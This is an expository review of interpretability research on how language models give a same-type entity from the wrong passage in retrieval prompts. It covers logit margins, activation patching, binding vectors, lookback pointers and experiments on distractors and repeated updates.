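# How Language Models Come to Answer with an Entity from the Wrong Passage: The Evidence from Circuits

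## Background: choosing one entity from several passages

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Many products that use language models first search a collection of documents, then paste several passages into the prompt, the text the model receives, followed by the user's question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The model should answer from the passage that bears on the question, but sometimes it gives a name, place or date of the right kind from a different passage. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal parts, have studied how models choose among such candidates, mostly on short artificial prompts.

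An invented case makes the error concrete. A prompt holds three passages about companies with similar names:

> The founder of Halden Optics is Clara Reed.
>
> The founder of Halden Robotics is Peter Lang.
>
> The founder of Halden Foods is Ruth Cole.

A question about Halden Robotics follows, and the prompt ends with "The founder of Halden Robotics is". The model continues with "Ruth Cole". Peter Lang is the *gold entity*, the correct answer to the question. Clara Reed and Ruth Cole are *distractor entities*, which appear in the prompt and have the same type as the gold entity but do not answer the question. Ruth Cole comes from a different passage from the gold entity, so the model has given a *wrong-passage answer*. Checking that the answer is a person's name and occurs in the supplied text would not catch this error.

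### From tokens to an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in the GPT-2 models that many of these studies use), it computes a score, the *logit*, for how well that token fits as the next one. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. The model predicts the first answer token at the *final position*, which is the last token of the prompt, here "is". Experimenters usually pick names that are one token long, so that a single prediction determines whether the model answers "Peter" or "Ruth".

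Between the input and the logits the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the *residual stream*. It starts as an encoding of the token itself, and each layer adds to it:

x(new) = x(old) + attention output + MLP output

The MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits by multiplying it by a fixed matrix, which holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Since the stream is a sum, an analyst can split it into terms and work out what each contributed to the logits.

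Only attention moves information from one position to another. Whatever the model uses from the third passage must therefore travel to the final position through attention heads, either straight from the passage or by way of tokens in between. GPT-2 small, a favourite of this literature, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A head does two jobs, and Elhage and colleagues showed that they come apart cleanly. One part, the query-key or QK circuit, decides where to read: it gives each position up to the current one a weight α, and the weights sum to one. The other part, the output-value or OV circuit, decides what to write given what the head has read. At the final position the head's output is

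o = Σ α(p) · W · x(p)

where x(p) is the residual stream at position p and W is the head's fixed OV matrix.

The split matters for the founders because a head that copies whatever name it reads supports the right answer when most of its attention weight is on "Peter" and the wrong one when most is on "Ruth". In the second case the copying still works, and the error lies in where the head reads, or in what earlier heads wrote into the final position to steer it. An induction head could also misread this prompt, because it promotes what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and "is" occurs three times earlier, each time before a different founder. A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that together carry out a task, and much of the evidence on wrong-passage answers comes from attempts to find one.

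### The logit margin

Most experiments compare the two entities using the *logit margin*, which is the logit of the gold entity minus the logit of the distractor entity at the final position. In an invented example, if the gold entity "Peter" has a logit of 14.2 and the distractor "Ruth" has a logit of 15.0, the margin is −0.8, and the model gives "Ruth" about 2.2 times the probability of "Peter" (*e*^0.8 ≈ 2.2). A positive margin means that "Peter" has a higher logit than "Ruth", but "Clara" or some unrelated word may still have a higher logit than both.

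Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used this measure in *Interpretability in the Wild* on unfinished sentences about two people. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with "Mary". Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small had a mean margin of 3.56 and gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3 percent of the time, but the right name's mean probability was only 49 percent. Most of the remaining probability went to words that were neither name, and the margin does not account for those words.

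This insensitivity is often an advantage. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the margin to probabilities because it leaves out components that merely favour names in general, and because each component adds to it more or less directly. By contrast, raising one logit by 2 can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They also warn that the margin can give false positives. In the invented example with a margin of −0.8, an intervention might lower the logit for "Peter" to 12.9 and the logit for "Ruth" to 12.5. The margin would then be +0.4, which looks like a repair, but support for the right answer would have fallen. The intervention may simply have damaged the model, so the two logits need to be reported separately.

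### What the standard experiments can establish

*Direct logit attribution* takes the output of one head at the final position and measures how far it points toward "Peter" and how far toward "Ruth". A head that scores −1.1 on the difference appears to lower the margin by 1.1. The method needs no intervention and quickly identifies candidate heads, but it measures only the direction of a head's output and ignores what later layers do with it. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found that six heads in a four-layer model removed about 91 percent of the output of a head two layers earlier. The earlier head's attribution score still favoured "bottom" over "top" at the end of a sentence about a cupboard. The score also favoured "bottom" when the researchers gave the head unrelated text, so it did not depend on the sentence. They advise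 pairing attribution with patching.

*Ablation* means removing a component's output to see how the model's answer changes. The simplest form sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, since later layers may rely on the component's usual level of output, so they replaced the output with its average over similar prompts. In the founders example, an average over many prompts about other companies would remove "Ruth" from a head's output but keep the general information that a person's name comes next. If the margin then rises, the wrong answer depended on that head, though the test doesn't show what information the head carried. If the margin doesn't change, that is only weak evidence that the head didn't matter, because other heads may compensate for its removal.

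*Patching*, also called an interchange intervention, is more selective. It replaces an internal activation with the value the same component had on another prompt. Suppose two prompts contain the same three passages, but one asks about Halden Robotics (the model answers Peter) and the other asks about Halden Foods (it answers Ruth). The experimenter runs the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs the second, replaces one head's output with the saved value and measures the margin. If the margin swings toward Peter, that output was enough to bring back the first answer. The reverse patch, from the Foods prompt into the Robotics prompt, tests whether the head's normal output was necessary to keep the answer Peter.

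Heimersheim and Nanda stress that spoiling parts of a model can identify different parts than restoring them. If either of two heads can do the job alone, spoiling one changes nothing, so a search for necessary parts misses both. A search for sufficient parts misses both heads when the job needs them together, because restoring only one changes nothing.

The choice of the second prompt also determines what patching can find. Changing the company in the question traces how the model represents the request. Changing "Peter" to another name traces where the model holds the founder's name, and swapping the order of the passages traces how it uses position. Patching cannot detect a component that behaves the same on both prompts, even if the answer depends heavily on it.

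Two recent results make single patching scores harder to trust. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) proved that the spoiling direction measures a head's own effect plus an interaction with the state of the rest of the model. They ranked heads by each direction on Wang and colleagues' task and compared the rankings, where a correlation of 1 would mean the same order. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.92 when the second prompt swapped the two names and 0.51 when it used unrelated names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, it fell to 0.15. Close pairs of prompts are therefore a much safer design. Interventions also often push internal states outside the range that ordinary text produces. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), this can activate otherwise idle pathways and so appear to confirm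 a wrong hypothesis.

*Attention knockout* blocks attention between chosen positions without removing any of the model's components. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) stopped the final position from attending to chosen earlier tokens across a window of neighbouring layers. With prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the model's answer by up to 60 percent. The method tests where information travels, not where it is stored. In the founders example, one would block the final position from attending to the third passage. If the margin turned positive, this would show that information moving directly from that passage to the final position at those layers contributed to the model's choice of "Ruth". The passage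 could still be the source of "Ruth" if the margin stayed negative, since that information may already have reached the question's tokens in earlier layers.

Knockout also increases a head's attention to the positions that remain, because its weights must still sum to one. If a head had 40 percent of its weight on the third passage, blocking that passage multiplies every other weight by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Part of any improvement may therefore come from the head attending more to the second passage.

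### Where the right answer comes from

Published experiments differ in where the model can find the gold entity, and a result from one arrangement may not carry over to another.

In the founder example, both candidates are in the prompt. This is the wrong-passage error proper, and the only case in which the model must tell two supplied facts apart. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studies this case using prompts like "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", with up to twenty such pairs. Wang and colleagues study it too, but their two names share a sentence, and the model can rule one out because it occurs twice. Other prompts add a second task. One template in Feng and Steinhardt's *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) states that each of two people lives in the capital of some country and asks which city one of them lives in, so the model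 has to pick the right country and then recall its capital. The story questions in Variengien and Winsor's *Look Before You Leap* (2023) ask for one attribute out of several, such as the city or the main character's name. The competing details often differ in type, which makes them easier to tell apart than three founders.

Many studies instead test memory against the prompt, using a gold entity that the model learned in training and a prompt that supplies only the rival. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In 96 percent of 10,000 cases, the model scored the false answer from the prompt above the true one it had learned. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, set a memorised capital city against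 a different one in the prompt and measured which of the two each attention head promotes. The rival can also come from a statement about a different subject. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, gave models the statement that bananas are white on the inside and then asked about mangoes.

In the founder example, any change that makes the model ignore the prompt will appear to fix the error, because the right answer is in the model's memory. But when the right answer is in the second passage, the same change may remove Peter along with Ruth.

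The remaining arrangement adds *irrelevant text without a rival answer*, such as a paragraph about tides in place of the passages on Optics and Foods. This text can lower the gold entity's score, but it contains no other founder for the model to name. It is only indirectly relevant to wrong-passage answers, because it shows how surrounding text weakens support for the gold entity.

### Five classes of context

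*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts the text placed before a query more finely, into five classes, and illustrates each with the query "The capital of Germany is". The third column gives the change in the logit of "Berlin" relative to the query alone.

| Class | Example | Change in "Berlin" | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 | Right answer supplied, no rival |
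| Counterfactual | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 | Memory against prompt |
| Related | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 | Memory against prompt |
| Irrelevant | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 | Irrelevant text |
| Random | "Calculator." | −0.2 | Irrelevant text |

They mainly study the irrelevant class and trace part of its harm to a few "intrusion heads". None of the five rows reproduces the founder example, which would need both the golden and the related sentence in one prompt.

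The related row is closest to the Halden case, since a true statement about France is related to the question about Germany much as the passage on Halden Foods is related to the question about Halden Robotics. In that row, the logit of "Berlin" went up. Kukreja and colleagues explain that such a sentence demonstrates the task by showing that the blank should be filled with a capital. But the column tracks only the gold entity and leaves out "Paris", so the gain does not show that the sentence is harmless. Niu and colleagues, who tracked both tokens, found that a token's appearance in the context can raise its probability by a factor of 10 to 100, usually from a very low start. A related passage can therefore raise the logit of the right answer and still reduce its lead over the wrong one.

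Kukreja and colleagues use "counterfactual" for a false answer about the subject of the query, as with Munich, whereas Niu and colleagues use it for a false statement about something else, such as one about green bananas before a question about mangoes. The passage on Halden Foods is true and concerns another company, so it counts as related context under both schemes.

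## What the wrong answers themselves show

Wrong answers are evidence even without access to a model's internals. A model that retained no information about the Halden founders might give each wrong name equally often, or make one up. If position or wording biases the model toward certain names, it should give those names more often than chance would predict. To collect such errors in large numbers, researchers mostly use a simpler task than the Halden passages, in which a label receives a series of values and the model must report the latest one. As in the Halden passages, the prompt contains both the gold entity, here the latest value, and distractor entities, here the earlier values. But these values all share a label, so only their order distinguishes them, whereas Peter Lang and Ruth Cole belong to different companies.

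### Repeated updates to one label

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models with 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters a list of changing values for 46 labels. The value of "visual art", for example, might change from "Pollock" to "Basquiat" and then to "seascape". Each label received between 3 and 400 values, with the updates for different labels shuffled together, and the prompt ended by asking for the latest value of every label. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 10 to 20 updates lowered accuracy about as much as going from 100 to 200. Accuracy fell more slowly in larger models.

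The type of error also changed with the number of updates. With few updates, most wrong answers were values that came just before the right one. With more updates, they came from much further back, and a small share had never appeared in the prompt. With the most updates, models increasingly returned these invented values, although many wrong answers still came from a label's first few updates.

An instruction to forget changed which wrong values models returned, even though it mentioned no value. Wang and Sun told models partway through a series of updates to forget all previous updates to a label. Accuracy improved by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates, but wrong answers for that label now clustered among the values given just before the instruction. Labels without an instruction showed no such cluster.

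In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models sequences of the same kind and asked for either the first or the latest value of each label, using identical sequences for both questions. With three values per label, the models averaged about 94 percent on both questions. With 300, they averaged 25 percent for the first value and 3 percent for the latest. Chattaraj and Raj summarised each model's accuracy across all numbers of values per label in a score with a maximum of about 188, and every model scored higher on first values. The mean gap was 69.5 points, or 1.73 times the standard deviation of the gaps. Early entries therefore interfered with later ones more than the reverse. Individual models' scores are less reliable, because GPT-5 and o1 have the same first-value score even though GPT-5 had 38 percent accuracy at 300 values and o1 had 100 percent.

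They also sorted the wrong answers of 54 models, 9,753 to the latest-value question and 5,409 to the first-value question:

| Wrong answer | Latest value requested | First value requested |
|---|---|---|
| Another value of the same label | 56.1% | 46.0% |
| No value | 42.5% | 50.8% |
| Nearly correct value | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Value of a different label | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Value found nowhere in the prompt | 0.2% | 0.9% |

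The 0.2 percent for invented values conflicts with the last stage in Wang and Sun's results. Wang and Sun may have counted values of other labels as invented, but those were also rare here. Chattaraj and Raj may also have removed the worst breakdowns by dropping any session in which they could extract answers for fewer than half of the labels.

### Which old value comes back

The studies also conflict on which old value the models give most often. When Chattaraj and Raj asked for the latest of three values per label, the wrong answers came mainly from the start of the sequence, with a mean position of 0.12 on a scale from 0 (first) to 1 (last). With more values per label, the mean moved toward 0.5, which a random choice among old values would also produce.

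Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, found a preference for recent values instead. They repeatedly reassigned a single variable among unrelated lines and asked Qwen2.5-7B for its current value. Of 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable, and the other two were also values from the prompt. With four old values to choose from, 81 percent of the old-value errors gave the most recent one, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. With eight, the share was 44 percent, compared with 12.5 percent by chance. The model never returned the first value. GPT-4o made seven errors with 64 old values, and each gave one of the two most recent.

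Guo and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different protocols. One difference is that Chattaraj and Raj's models had to report 46 labels at once, but neither study varied the number of labels alone. Wang and Sun also required 46 answers and still found errors close to the latest value at low loads, so the number of labels can't be the whole explanation.

Repeating an old value also affects the answer. Guo and colleagues wrote dialogues in which a user changes preferences about meals, music and ways of learning. When the user mentioned an old value again near the question, Qwen2.5-7B returned an old value in 75.5 to 94.5 percent of dialogues. Some of those answers may be reasonable, since a user who brings up a former preference might be returning to it. In a fairer version, the user said explicitly that the old value no longer applied. Moving that remark closer to the question, without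 changing any message, still raised the share of answers that gave an old value from 14.8 to 36.7 percent. GPT-4o never gave an old value with the remark in either position.

The same dialogues produced some confusion between subjects. When the user changed a different preference just before the question and did not repeat the old value, Qwen gave an old value in 16.0 percent of dialogues and the other preference in 16.5 percent. Giving the other preference is closer to the Halden error, but the answer can also be of the wrong type. In one dialogue, the question was about a music genre and the answer was "pescatarian". Guo and colleagues also ran a test with chains of variable assignments, where confusion between subjects was far more common, and 99.5 percent of the strict failures included a value from the wrong chain. Such errors are therefore rare in the update experiments partly because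 of the task.

The answer format also affects what we can learn from counting errors. On a benchmark of changing preferences, Qwen2.5-7B was almost equally accurate with free-form and multiple-choice answers, but old preferences made up 82 percent of its free-form errors and only 29 percent of its multiple-choice errors.

Stronger models mostly solve the simplest version of the task. With 256 old values, GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. But on logs of 2,048 warehouse and software operations, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered only 9 of 40 questions about the current state. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 18, and nine of its responses were cut off at the output limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt stated the current state directly.

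### Longer text or more rivals

Each extra update adds a rival and also lengthens the prompt. Wang and Sun tried to separate these effects by fixing the sequence and varying how many of its 46 labels the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly perfect with two labels but fell below 5 percent with all 46. Neither prompt length nor added rivals can explain that drop, because both the length and the rivals stayed the same while the number of answers the model had to produce grew.

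In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) used prompts that contain a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and end by asking for that code. With length and the statement's position held fixed, Liu filled the rest of the prompt with either neutral text or competing statements about secret codes. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 with neutral text, but was between 0.11 and 0.21 with competing statements. At 32,000 tokens, neutral numbers left the median probability of the right code almost unchanged, while competing statements reduced it by a factor of more than 100.

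Nearly all the loss in accuracy came from statements that gave the river a different code. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, five small models had accuracies of 0.97 to 1.00 when no such statement was present and 0.25 to 0.52 when at least one was. Codes for other things, such as a bottle or a tree, had almost no effect. The experiment shows that rival codes lower the probability of the target code, while length does not. But many of the resulting errors are guesses, because the prompts do not indicate which of two codes for the river is correct.

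The harmless statements about other objects are the closer match to the Halden passages. They did not mislead even small models, which suggests that a plainly different subject is usually enough to prevent the error, at least in short prompts. Liu could not test these statements alone in longer prompts, because every prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained a second code for the right object.

*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) mixed one passage containing the answer with filler that included "hard" passages, which a keyword search returned as relevant to the question but which did not contain the answer. The study held total length fixed and varied the share of hard passages in the filler. On one set of questions at 128,000 tokens, making the first tenth of the filler hard caused 58 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss in accuracy. If each hard passage did equal damage, that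 first tenth would have caused 10 percent.

They explain the curve by the way attention weights must sum to one. Suppose that all passages have the same length, that a head scores the right passage higher than each easy passage by Δe and higher than each hard passage by Δh, and that there are *n*e easy and *n*h hard passages. The right passage's share of the head's attention is then

share = 1 / (1 + *n*e · e^(−Δe) + *n*h · e^(−Δh))

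Gao and colleagues measured the right passage's advantage on the Llama-3.1-8B heads that attend to it most, and found it was about 7 to 10 over easy passages and 2 to 3 over hard ones. If the advantages are 8 and 2.5, for example, and there are 1,000 other passages, the right passage gets 75 percent of the attention when all the others are easy. Its share drops to 11 percent when just a tenth of them are hard, and to about 1 percent when all of them are.

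Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, kept 20 passages in each prompt but replaced 15 of the 19 hard passages with less relevant ones. Phi-2, a small model, then answered exactly correctly 30.5 percent of the time, up from 24.5 percent but still far below the 52.5 percent it reached with the right passage alone. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 4.5 points, but the confidence interval included zero, and the model gained nothing when the passages were longer. Each prompt still contained four hard passages, which would still do much of the harm if Gao and colleagues are right.

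Longer prompts lower accuracy when they contain competing information. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues kept about 26,000 tokens of hard passages and removed random passages until the prompt shrank from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens. Accuracy rose almost as much as when they removed hard passages at the same rate. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern. With two old values in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 91 percent at 20 lines to 70 percent at 80 lines, but without old values it was nearly perfect at every length. These results suggest that neutral text alone has little effect on simple retrieval, but that added text makes existing competition worse.

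Similarity has a comparable effect on reasoning models. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distracting text to eleven benchmarks. On one that requires combining facts from several passages, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3 without distractors, 85.0 with a random document and 37.4 with text written to resemble what the question needed. Across benchmarks, accuracy fell and reasoning grew longer as the added text became more similar to the question. Neither they nor the two studies of real passages counted which wrong answers the models gave, so their results show that similar text lowers accuracy, but not that the models gave a rival name instead of the right one.

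### Attention in correct and wrong answers

If rivals cause wrong answers by drawing attention away from the right statement, that statement should receive less attention when the answer is wrong. Liu measured the attention from the final position to the right statement in eight heads. Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of this attention explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in the loss within each model, while the logarithm of length explained 2 to 8 percent. Among prompts without a second code for the same object, attention explained only 2 to 10 percent.

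Lee and colleagues compared correct and wrong answers from Qwen3-4B-Thinking on easy arithmetic questions padded with irrelevant figures, such as the probable weight of a cat in a question about how many animals someone has. The model attended much more to the irrelevant text when it answered wrongly. This is a correlation, because they did not change the attention to see whether the answer changed. The correct and wrong answers also came from different questions, so a confusing question could have caused both the extra attention and the error. The faulty reasoning could also have caused the extra attention, since a model that has started to reason about the cat's weight is more likely to attend to it again. The irrelevant figures were not rival names, so the result bears only indirectly on wrong-passage answers.

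Guo and colleagues also compared the models' attention on old values with their attention on the current one, at the position where the answer begins. In Qwen2.5-7B, the old values' share was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B, which makes the same kind of error, the difference was 1.2 points, which they could not distinguish from zero. Average attention is therefore not a reliable sign of this failure in every model.

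They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to identify the current value. When the models answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current one a mean probability of 85 percent in Qwen and 82 percent in Llama. Probes trained on shuffled labels gave it only 3 to 6 percent. The models' internal state therefore still contained information about the current value, but a probe cannot show that a model uses that information.

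Patching 120 failed Qwen prompts with activations from successful versions, in which the earlier assignments belonged to other variables, provides causal evidence. Key vectors help determine where attention heads attend. Replacing those of the old assignments restored on average 49 percent of the difference in logit margin between the failed and successful runs, while replacing that of the current assignment made the margin worse. In Pythia-160M, one influential head gave the current value 57 percent of its attention when the model answered correctly and 8 percent when it answered with an old value. How strongly the head would promote the current value after attending to it hardly changed (0.20 and 0.18). This suggests that the fault lies in where the head attends rather than in what it copies, though the evidence comes from one head in a model much smaller than Qwen.

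### Constraints on any mechanism

Wrong values come overwhelmingly from the prompt. When a model in Chattaraj and Raj's latest-value test gave a wrong value, it was another value of the same label about 97 percent of the time. The mechanism must therefore carry a candidate from the prompt to the answer. The errors don't fit an account in which the model loses the information in the passages and generates a plausible name instead, except perhaps at the extreme loads where Wang and Sun saw invented values.

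The mechanism must also favour some candidates over others. A wrong candidate is more likely to be chosen if it shares a subject with the question, appears near the question or is repeated, and under some conditions if it comes first. Position alone would not explain why codes for other objects did so little harm in Liu's prompts, and the subject alone would not explain why moving an old preference changes the answer.

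Models make more errors when there are more close rivals to the target and when those rivals are more similar to it. Competition for attention would produce this pattern, but so would competition between the candidates' logits in the final softmax. The pattern therefore does not show at which of these two stages the right answer loses.

Outputs alone also don't show whether the model failed at linking or at copying. If it answers "Ruth Cole" to the question about Halden Robotics, it may have linked Ruth Cole to the wrong company while reading the passages, or it may have linked every founder correctly and then copied the wrong name at the final position. Both faults produce the same answer, and both could become more common as similar companies are added. Distinguishing them requires changing the link inside the model and checking whether the answer changes with it.

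## Swapping internal states: how models link an entity to its facts

Feng and Steinhardt changed such links directly in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*. In one of their prompts about capital cities, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model can learn these pairings only from the prompt, and keeping them from getting mixed up is the *binding problem*. A model that reads about the three Halden companies must likewise pair each founder with the right company.

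### Binding vectors

Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model marks the two members of a pair with matching labels. In their account, the internal state at "Alice" is the sum of a vector for the name and a vector for "first pair". The state at "France" has the same structure, and "Bob" and "Thailand" carry labels for the second pair. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose label matches his. For pair number k,

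state at the entity = f(entity) + b(k)

state at the attribute = g(attribute) + c(k)

where the attribute is what the prompt states about the entity, and b(k) and c(k) are the *binding vectors*. They depend on the number of the pair and not on the words in it.

A binding vector never occurs without a word, so the experimenters could not measure one directly. Instead, they estimated the difference between two. Over 500 samples, they averaged the state at the second country and subtracted the average state at the first. The countries varied from prompt to prompt, so their own vectors cancelled out, leaving roughly c(2) − c(1). Adding this difference to the first country's state and subtracting it from the second's swaps the binding vectors without changing the words. If the account is right, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

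The table gives LLaMA-30B's accuracy, judged by what the prompt originally said.

| Binding vectors exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The countries' | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| The people's | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

If the intervention had merely damaged the model, the model would have guessed between the two countries and scored about 0.5. Scores near zero mean that the model consistently gave the other person's city. Exchanging both sets of vectors made the labels match again, and accuracy recovered. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.97 or higher, so the effect depends on the vectors' particular direction.

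The exchange also affected answers that required a further reasoning step. In a harder version, the question listed a favourite colour for the resident of each of several cities and asked for Alice's. LLaMA-65B scored 0.73 and 0.79 on the two people without intervention, 0.24 to 0.28 after one exchange, and 0.71 and 0.77 after both exchanges.

A wrong link is thus enough to produce a wrong answer, even when the later steps work normally. If the same swap worked on Peter Lang and Ruth Cole, the model would name Ruth Cole as the founder of Halden Robotics. Faulty linking could therefore cause wrong-passage answers, but the swap doesn't show that ordinary errors arise this way.

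Feng and Steinhardt found binding vectors in every sufficiently large model they tested from the Pythia and LLaMA families, and the exchange worked more reliably in larger models. The vectors also carried over between tasks. On prompts with three people and countries, vectors estimated from sentences about food gave an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.88 for the task's own vectors and 0.33 for chance. Vectors from a task with sentence-long biographies gave 0.47. In one multiple-choice task, the model tied each letter directly to its option instead of giving both a shared label.

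A model could also label every founder and still confuse two of them because their labels are too similar. In LLaMA-13B, the experimenters removed the difference between two pairs' labels, which reduced accuracy to chance, and then gave each pair a new vector. Accuracy recovered when the new vectors were far apart but stayed near 50 percent when they were close together.

### Order of mention

Which labels are alike depends on what they encode. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) studied this in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, using prompts that put seven objects in seven boxes. One prompt says first that the coffee is in Box Z, then places six other objects in the other boxes, and the model has to complete "Box Z contains the". They collected the internal states at the box letters in such queries and looked for the directions along which the states varied most. In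 the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, one direction followed the order in which the prompt had mentioned the boxes, whatever their letters.

Dai and colleagues then moved the state at "Z" along this direction in equal steps. Instead of "coffee", the model answered "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat", repeating "map" and skipping "coat". They explain that each position in the order covers a range along the direction, so a step can land in the same range or skip the next one. Entities that are neighbours in the text are therefore also neighbours in the model's internal code, which suggests that a small error in the code would lead the model to an adjacent entity.

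Filler words at the start of the prompt shift the position of every token but leave the order of mention unchanged, and the direction had almost no correlation with the amount of filler. This helps explain why the answers barely changed in an earlier experiment, in which Feng and Steinhardt altered the position signals of finished states so that the two people appeared to have traded places. A model seems to number the pairs as it reads them, and changing the position signals afterwards does not change that numbering.

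The numbering appears even when the prompt doesn't state which object belongs with which box. When the prompt said only that the objects and boxes were scattered around, the objects' order codes still correlated strongly with those of the boxes. The direction thus mainly records sequence, and the model uses sequence as a sign that two things belong together, which could cause errors in real passages.

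Passages also tend to state several facts about each entity. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used texts in which, for example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the internal state at each city name encoded one number for the person and another for the relation. These numbers give the city's position in a grid, where Berlin is in the cell for the second person and second relation. Changing either number lowered the logit of the original answer and raised that of the answer in the neighbouring cell.

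On this grid, a wrong-passage answer keeps the relation but moves to another person, such as answering Perm instead of Berlin. Moving to another relation gives a different fact about the right person, such as Austin. Relations with similar meanings also had similar codes, so "works as" was closer to "serves as" than to "hates being". Facts of a similar kind may therefore be easier to confuse, although the patching experiments did not measure this.

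### Pointers and addresses

The model must use the label to find the answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this step in short stories about two characters who each fill a container with a drink. In the pattern they call a *lookback*, the model makes two copies of a reference, such as a character's place in the order of mention. One copy, the *address*, is stored at an earlier token next to information the model may need later. The other, the *pointer*, goes to a later token, such as the last one in the prompt. Attention at the later token then matches the pointer to the address and copies the information to that token. An induction head makes only one such copy, on the token after the earlier occurrence.

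Llama-3-70B-Instruct uses two lookbacks to answer. In the *binding lookback*, it uses the character and container in the question to find whether the relevant drink came first or second. In the *answer lookback*, it uses that order number to fetch the drink's name.

The most convincing evidence is a patch that makes the model give an answer wrong for both prompts. In the original story, the first drink is beer, the second is coffee, and the correct answer is coffee. In the other story, the characters appear in the opposite order, the drinks are new, and the correct answer is the first drink, tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the state at the final position from this story into the original one. If the state already held the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If it held only a pointer to the first drink, the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer",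 as it did.

Patching between layers 34 and 52 gave "beer", and patching after layer 56 gave "tea". The final position therefore holds a pointer in the earlier layers and the answer in the later ones. The "beer" answer closely resembles a wrong-passage answer, because the model correctly fetched the item that a wrong pointer selected. But Prakash and colleagues used 80 stories that the model answered correctly, so they traced successful retrieval and did not show that a wrong pointer causes the model's own mistakes.

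Sometimes the text changes the links, for example when two characters exchange what they hold. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) found that after a swap, the model makes a local change to the relevant link instead of rebuilding the state of the whole scene. It then reads the answer through the binding labels. An update could therefore fail even if the model had linked everything correctly beforehand.

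### Three ways to find the right entity

With two characters, the order of mention is enough to find the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether it is still enough with up to 20 *entity groups*, where a group is a set of entities that one clause ties together, such as "Ann" and "ale" in "Ann loves ale". They distinguish three mechanisms by the information that the final position holds just before the model fetches its answer:

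- The *positional mechanism* uses the place of the relevant group in the list, such as "second group".
- The *lexical mechanism* uses the entity named in the question, such as "Ann", and fetches what belongs with it.
- The *reflexive mechanism* uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer entity.

On an ordinary prompt, all three lead to the same answer. To separate them, the researchers built pairs of prompts such as these:

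| | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Group 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Group 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Group 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

They patched the final-position state from the second prompt into the original prompt. The second prompt asks about Ann, who is in its second group. If the model uses positional information, it should therefore choose the second group of the original and answer "jam". If it uses lexical information, it should answer "ale", which Ann loves in the original. If it uses reflexive information, it should answer "pie", wherever that word occurs. If the patch has no effect, the answer remains "tea". Each possibility gives a different word, so the answer shows which information the model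 used.

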